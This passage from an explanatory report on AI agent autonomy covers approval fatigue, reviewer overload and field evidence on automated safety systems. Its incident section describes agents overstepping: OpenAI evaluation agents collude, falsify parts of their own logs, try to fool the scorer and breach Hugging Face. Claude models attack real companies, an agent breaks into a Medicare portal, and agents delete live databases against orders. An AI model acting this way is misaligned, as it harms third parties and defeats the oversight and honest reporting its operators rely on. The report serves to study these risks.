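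*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of programmers' sessions with agents, found instead that users interrupted more often than agents stopped to ask. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they let the agent finish and then corrected it. A programmer can usually wait because she can discard bad code. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), only 44% of the agent-written code in those 6,000 sessions survived into the final saved changes. If the accounts manager waits for her agent to finish, she may be unable to recover money it has already sent.

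### Automatic approval and experience

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this and the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

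The experienced users were also unusually active. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures that use different definitions. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

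In August, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans so that the agent no longer asks about each action in new sessions. Instead, an automated check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Someone who never opens the settings now gives the agent more autonomy than a similar user did a year earlier, without deciding to. The accounts agent's supplier could make the same choice for the manager in a routine update.

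### How many actions are risky or irreversible

Claude classified only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as involving a person. But customers may also review an agent's work later, which the records wouldn't show.

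Even at 0.8%, an agent that took 100 steps a night would take about 24 irreversible steps a month. The rate would probably be higher for an agent that pays bills, because nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering, where people can test and undo most changes. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

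Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means a mistake would have no consequences. Most actions scored low, but some scores are hard to interpret. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which seems low if the money was real, but Anthropic cannot tell whether it was. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

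### What deployed products allow

Users can only choose among the settings a product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025 and placed them on the five-level scale of user roles, from operator to observer.

Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, because they wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operated at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five gave users no way to step in during a task. Business agents were at levels 1 or 2 while somebody set them up, but often at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when a new email or a changed record could start them with nobody present. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that acted autonomously had no documented way to do this.

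Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may not cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent adds.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, so they may have missed tests that developers ran but didn't publish. They gave companies four weeks to send corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. They included only products with a minimum level of autonomy, so their index cannot show how much autonomy agents have in general.

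### Whether reviewers can keep up

A company can let its agents work freely and have people check the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that tried to double its engineers' output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year target for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

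| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Total pull requests | – | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | – | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

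By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer's load doubled, and reviewers handled it mostly by approving more changes without comment. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose roughly ninefold.

Yet the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes also fell slightly. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well.

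He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and a count of reversals omits undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company gave them unlimited tool budgets. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46 times, well below the overall doubling.

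Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy automation, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so agents cannot account for the whole difference.

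People also help agents before the final review. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People had intervened at least once in over half of the tasks of this length that its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. Some interventions may have been brief hints, so the figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without them.

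This help becomes harder to sustain as the number of agents grows. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A researcher with the average workload could give each hour of agent time less than 20 minutes of attention, even if she did nothing else.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for each action makes an agent wait until somebody answers, but people who receive many requests gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

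Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

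Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, and tired testers were hardly more likely than that to refuse a dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but the off-switch game showed that approval is worth little if it barely depends on what the agent proposes.

In the earlier example of 100 malicious emails, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the bad changes would lower the attacker's chance of success only slightly, from 63% to about 58%.

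The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful, though they did not know what the test measured. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check.

The form of a request seems to affect how often users reject it. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the difference shows that users do not approve everything out of habit.

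*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically because the user had switched off approval requests, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. An accounts manager would be more likely to catch a fraud if the request read "pay £40,000 to an account added today" than if it read "run supplier update".

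### What people say they would let an agent do

Researchers can survey people about autonomy before habit and deadlines affect their choices. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) did this for agents that manage personal privacy. They interviewed 12 people about their privacy difficulties, designed nine imaginary agents, and presented the agents in illustrated stories to 116 participants in the United States. Participants rated how relevant each situation was and how well the agent would handle it, then ranked the ideas.

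In one story, Peter regrets pictures he posted as a teenager. An agent checks in with him from time to time, and when his preferences change it "automatically reviews and adjusts the data he has previously shared with apps". This idea ranked second, behind an agent for managing digital identities and ahead of a "history sweeper". All three had partial or full autonomy, and participants said they trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

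The top three agents also all dealt with information that people had already shared. Participants may have liked the help with an overwhelming clean-up more than the autonomy. The first-placed idea had an 80% chance of being preferred to the last-placed one, but this does not mean that 80% of people would let the agent into their accounts. Peter's story also ends well, and participants might have answered differently if the agent had deleted his only copy of a family photograph.

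People's observed behaviour differs from these wishes, but not consistently in one direction. Participants in the privacy survey favoured considerable autonomy for an agent they had never used, while most new Claude Code users kept the manual approvals that were then the default. The two groups and their tasks differ too much to show whether either group would choose differently in the other's position. The default settings may explain much of the new users' caution, and fatigue may explain some of the later shift away from manual approval.

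*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. People may approve out of habit or to meet a deadline. Participants also described agents that did more than they had asked without exceeding their permissions. When a user refuses an agent's request, it usually looks for another way to reach the goal. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but feels like overreach if she objected to the goal. An accounts manager who refuses to let her agent cancel a payment may not want it to email the supplier for a refund instead.

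### Mistakes that usage records leave out

Records of interruptions and corrections include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Suppose the accounts agent makes ten mistakes in its first month and the manager corrects six. The next month it handles more bills and makes 15 mistakes, but the manager is busier and corrects only three. Corrections have halved, which looks like progress, but uncorrected mistakes have risen from four to 12. Anthropic's staff intervened less often over the second half of 2025, from 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Claude also rated twice as many of their hardest tasks as successful, which suggests real improvement, but Claude could have missed the same errors as the staff.

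In *SWE-chat*, programmers who had the agent write all their code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for those who wrote their own. A program with such a weakness can work normally until somebody exploits it, which may be months after the session that created it.

Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. Such actions appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Because the review covered only flagged sessions, these figures are not rates for ordinary use. The review was also limited to customers who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not show that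 the automated check prevented harm.

Other harms don't appear in the agent's records. If the accounts agent wrongly holds an honest supplier's payment, its log will show a successful hold. The supplier may miss its own payroll and complain by phone to an office that has no reason to tell the agent's developer. If the agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier keeps quiet, even the manager may never find out.

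## Incidents in which agents acted beyond what they were asked

When someone notices that an agent has overstepped, they may reconstruct what happened and publish an incident report. These reports cover overstepping that occurred outside tests designed to look for it, and some include notes the model wrote as it worked. Of the five best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, three happened while developers were testing models for other purposes and two happened during ordinary work.

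### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

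The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and obtain a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store.

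On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the specified flaw could not reveal the flag. It left a request for help in the store, where other agents found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's automated scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. However, the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

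One agent with a large computing allowance sent out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group learn about the scorer. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found false entries, all apparently small trials, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them.

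The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents eventually took part, including over 90% of those active on the message board at the time.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. They had a model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. In 21 cases the reasoning also mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the possibility that the agents were looking for the answers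 themselves. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier run could reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked.

The agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, but they rarely held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

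The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. Credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face already knew an attacker had stolen.

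OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the software store in May, and an internal team noticed this, along with some forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After agents overloaded the store on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. It replaced the store, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

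### What the test's design contributed

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, but the figures strongly suggest that agents looked for illegitimate ways to finish when they had no legitimate one.

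OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with enough computing time to run for days. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the board. A single agent with an impossible task might have tried a few tricks and stopped, but in this test agents could build on what earlier ones had learned.

Training had also prepared the agents for this. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed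 to the model.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. When it gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product in preliminary experiments, their tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. If that result holds outside OpenAI's own experiments, customers face a much smaller risk than the July tests suggest.

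The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI set its dates and could redact non-public information, and the investigators agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

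### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find a secret on a simulated network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

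In four of the runs, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

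Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

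An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Three incidents that are not directly comparable are very weak evidence of a trend, though Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best.

The earliest incident dated from April, but none of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach in late July had not noticed anything. It is less clear here than in the Hugging Face case that the models acted without instruction. Anthropic had told them to attack something and had not limited where they could look for the flag, but nobody had directed them to attack these companies.

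### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents presented to the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

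The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal had a security flaw. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal does not hold individual records.

The delay in reporting caused at least as much anger as the breach itself, which took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.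 The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until four days later.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it better to tell them even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future.

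The Medicare incident is the clearest case of uninstructed action among the three. Agents in ExploitGym and Anthropic's exercises were told to break into something, but the Medicare agent had only been given a research question.

### Two deleted databases

The other cases come from people using commercial products. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

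Lemkin published his account and screenshots of the conversation on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said that Replit was starting to separate test and live databases automatically. The details of the conversation, however, come from Lemkin.

In April 2026 Jer Crane reported a similar loss at PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded. A programming agent in the Cursor code editor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test copy of the company's system when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its recent backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway confirmed the deletion and later restored the data, but until then rental firms had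 to piece together bookings from other records.

In both cases the agent gave an explanation when its user demanded one. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. These explanations are poor evidence of what caused the mistake, because a model asked to explain a mistake will usually write something plausible, whether or not it is true. The notes in the Hugging Face transcripts are better evidence because the agents wrote them before acting.

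| Case | What people asked for | Limit that was missing or failed | How it came to light | Known harm | Uninstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Attack practice programs through a specified flaw | A shared software store led to other agents and the internet; staff let earlier runs continue | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later recognised its own agents | Code run on 41 machines; private code and data taken | Yes |
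| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Find a secret on a simulated network | Internet access left open; no limits on where to look | Anthropic reviewed old runs | Three organisations breached; harmful package run on 15 systems | Partly: told to attack, but not these targets |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Research medical spending | No usual safeguards on the agent; a flaw in the portal | OpenAI reviewed old runs | Non-public statistics and file names seen | Yes |
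| Replit, July 2025 | Build an application, then leave it unchanged | No separation between test and live data | The user noticed | Live database deleted, then restored | Yes, against an explicit order |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test copy | An access token with too much power; backups kept with the data | The user noticed | Live database deleted, then restored; bookings disrupted | Yes |

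### Bad configuration or bad choices

Anthropic believes that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around the model. Its models had reason to think everything they could reach was simulated. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement about a similar mistake in a separate test that Irregular ran. Internet access was again left open by mistake, a fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site.

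Every case in the table includes a familiar security weakness, such as a powerful token in a file or live data that a test could reach. Better security would have prevented most of the harm, whatever the agents were inclined to do. The accounts also don't suggest malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do.

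Agents in the same situation behaved differently, which the configuration view does not explain. One agent on the message board refused to attack Hugging Face, while hundreds of others with the same access joined in. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it learned its target was real, but Opus 4.7 did not. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also knew they were out of scope, so clearer rules would not have corrected a misunderstanding. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

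Developers benefit if people attribute these incidents to configuration errors, which are easy to fix and reflect less badly on the models they sell. However, Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed about its surroundings, and plans more training to address this. OpenAI also accepts that the July attack reflects misaligned behaviour.

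Configuration and the agents' choices both contributed, since the harm needed an open path and an agent that took it, but their relative weight differs from case to case. Configuration explains most of what Anthropic's internal model did, because the model stopped once it had the facts. It explains much less about the Medicare agent, which had a research question to answer and responded to a refusal from one government body by breaking into the website of another. The agents' choices also mattered a good deal at Hugging Face, but that does not excuse OpenAI, whose training had rewarded similar choices.

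The distinction matters to an operator because ordinary office security relies on most staff not trying every means of access they find. A password in an old email is a small risk if the only likely reader is a clerk who would never think of using it on the bank's website, but the risk grows with an agent that searches the whole mailbox whenever a task gets stuck. The accounts manager should remove the password in either case, but if agents' choices are part of the cause, that will not be enough, because she cannot list everything else an agent might find and use.

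### What incident reports leave out

A single well-documented case proves that something can happen and often shows how. Before July 2026, one could reasonably doubt that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack a company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler draws a similar conclusion from the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. It says they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical, though they do not establish an industry pattern.

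Incident reports are weak evidence of how often agents overstep. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real company when it can, because most of the runs may have had no open path to the internet, and in many the model may have found its flag without looking further.

Incident reports, like usage records, leave out whatever nobody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old records. In October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search, and it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. A smaller developer could not afford this and might honestly report that it knew of no incidents.

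Counts of reported incidents can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Suppose one developer reviews all of its 100,000 runs and finds ten incidents. Another has 100 incidents in the same number of runs but reviews only one run in 50, so it finds about two. The second developer would report one-fifth as many incidents as the first, although its agents overstep ten times as often. Similarly, a rise in reported incidents could mean closer review, more incidents, or both. Several of the 2026 disclosures followed reviews that the Hugging Face attack had prompted, so they partly reflect closer review.

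Incident collections inherit these gaps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst. In the OECD's incident monitor, whose entries are partly AI-generated, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the three breaches to misconfigured test environments. Someone counting causes from such entries would file all three under configuration and miss that one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on.

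Reports also leave out occasions when an agent did well, such as when it found a powerful token and left it alone, or noticed a wrong command and asked before running it. They omit the databases that people would have deleted without any agent, so they cannot show whether agents make such losses more or less common.

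## Trials and field records of autonomous systems that prevent harm

Measuring how much harm an autonomous system prevents requires estimating what would have happened without it. Engineers have done this for years with safety devices in cars and aircraft, and researchers have begun to do it with AI systems that repair software or train other models to behave better.

A system that acts without being asked could lower risk by acting before a person has time to, watching for longer than a person can stay alert, doing work that people neglect, or repairing a fault before an attacker exploits it. Besides holding a duplicate payment overnight, the accounts agent might read the four-hundredth invoice as carefully as the first, and check old supplier records that no clerk has time for. The baseline for comparison varies, and may be a slow person, a tired person, or no one doing the work.

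Machines can also take over dangerous jobs, but this is a weaker argument for autonomy, because a remote-controlled robot keeps a person out of a minefield just as well with an operator deciding every move.

### Acting before a person could

Automatic emergency braking measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not respond. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, Jessica Cicchino compared cars of the same models with and without such systems, allowing for other factors that affect crash risk. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that could also brake by themselves 50% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

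The difference between those figures is a rough estimate of the added benefit of a system that acts instead of only alerting someone. It is rough because the two systems came on different vehicle models, and because people who pay for optional safety equipment may drive more carefully than people who don't, which the study could not fully adjust for.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can prevent a crash when the pilot is unable to respond to a warning. F-16 fighters have carried it since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the dive that followed.

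The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This count has no control group. Investigators reconstruct each flight and judge whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. The judgment is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot might have pulled up in time. The designers ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, followed by not interfering with the pilot and then avoiding the ground. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted.

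### Watching without tiring

Driverless cars provide the largest record of a machine that monitors its surroundings continuously and acts on what it detects. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same four US cities from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the taxis had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. Chance alone could easily have moved the taxis' count up or down by 16, which would put the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

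Most of the work in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) was deciding which crashes to count, because federal rules made companies report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only 22% of 736 crashes. Another reader might have kept more, but Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 of its driverless crashes. The human crash rate is also probably too low, because many drivers fail to report crashes that they should, and this biases the comparison against Waymo.

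Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles, its rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Waymo's own comparison now covers 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about three crashes instead of 58. For San Francisco, it reports 90% fewer injury crashes, far more than the 35% reduction in the independent study. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to reflect which parts of a city its cars use most.

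Waymo's method has been peer-reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper in the series, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Two newer Waymo studies, which Awan (2026) describes as peer-reviewed in *Waymo research*, refine the benchmark for time and place, since crash risk during a weekday commute differs from the risk near bars late at night.

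Waymo's autonomous cars had far fewer insurance claims than human drivers, and the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

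Critics still object to using the average human driver as a baseline, which Streetsblog calls a "way too low" bar. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a city choosing between driverless taxis and more buses would need a different comparison. For a passenger whose other choice is an ordinary taxi, the human average is closer to the right baseline.

All these figures are for one company. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* cites an older study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles did worse than human drivers when turning and at dawn or dusk.

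### Repairing software before an attack

From 2023 to 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software by themselves. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. According to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), the rules prohibited human interaction during the scored round.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct the final from its records and the teams' code. For about 143 hours, the systems worked on 53 challenges based on real open-source programs, including some that hospitals and other critical services rely on. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that the models could not have seen them in training.

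A system could prove that a flaw existed by submitting an input that made the program fail, or submit a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late answers lost up to half their value, and a team with many wrong answers lost part of its score. The systems also had to judge whether security alerts from other software were real.

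| Flaws | Found | Patched | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 planted flaws | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | DARPA |
| Real flaws, as announced in August 2025 | 18 | 11 | DARPA |
| Real flaws, after later analysis | 25 | 12 | Zhang and colleagues |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that patches took 45 minutes on average. The seven systems together found 86% of the planted flaws, and no single system did as well. The share found was originally 77%, but it rose when DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

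DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares this with rewards for human bug-hunters, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful "task" could be a patch, a proof, a correct verdict on an alert, or a report linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because the seven teams often repaired the same flaw. It also leaves out two years of engineers' work, so it is too low for a complete budget.

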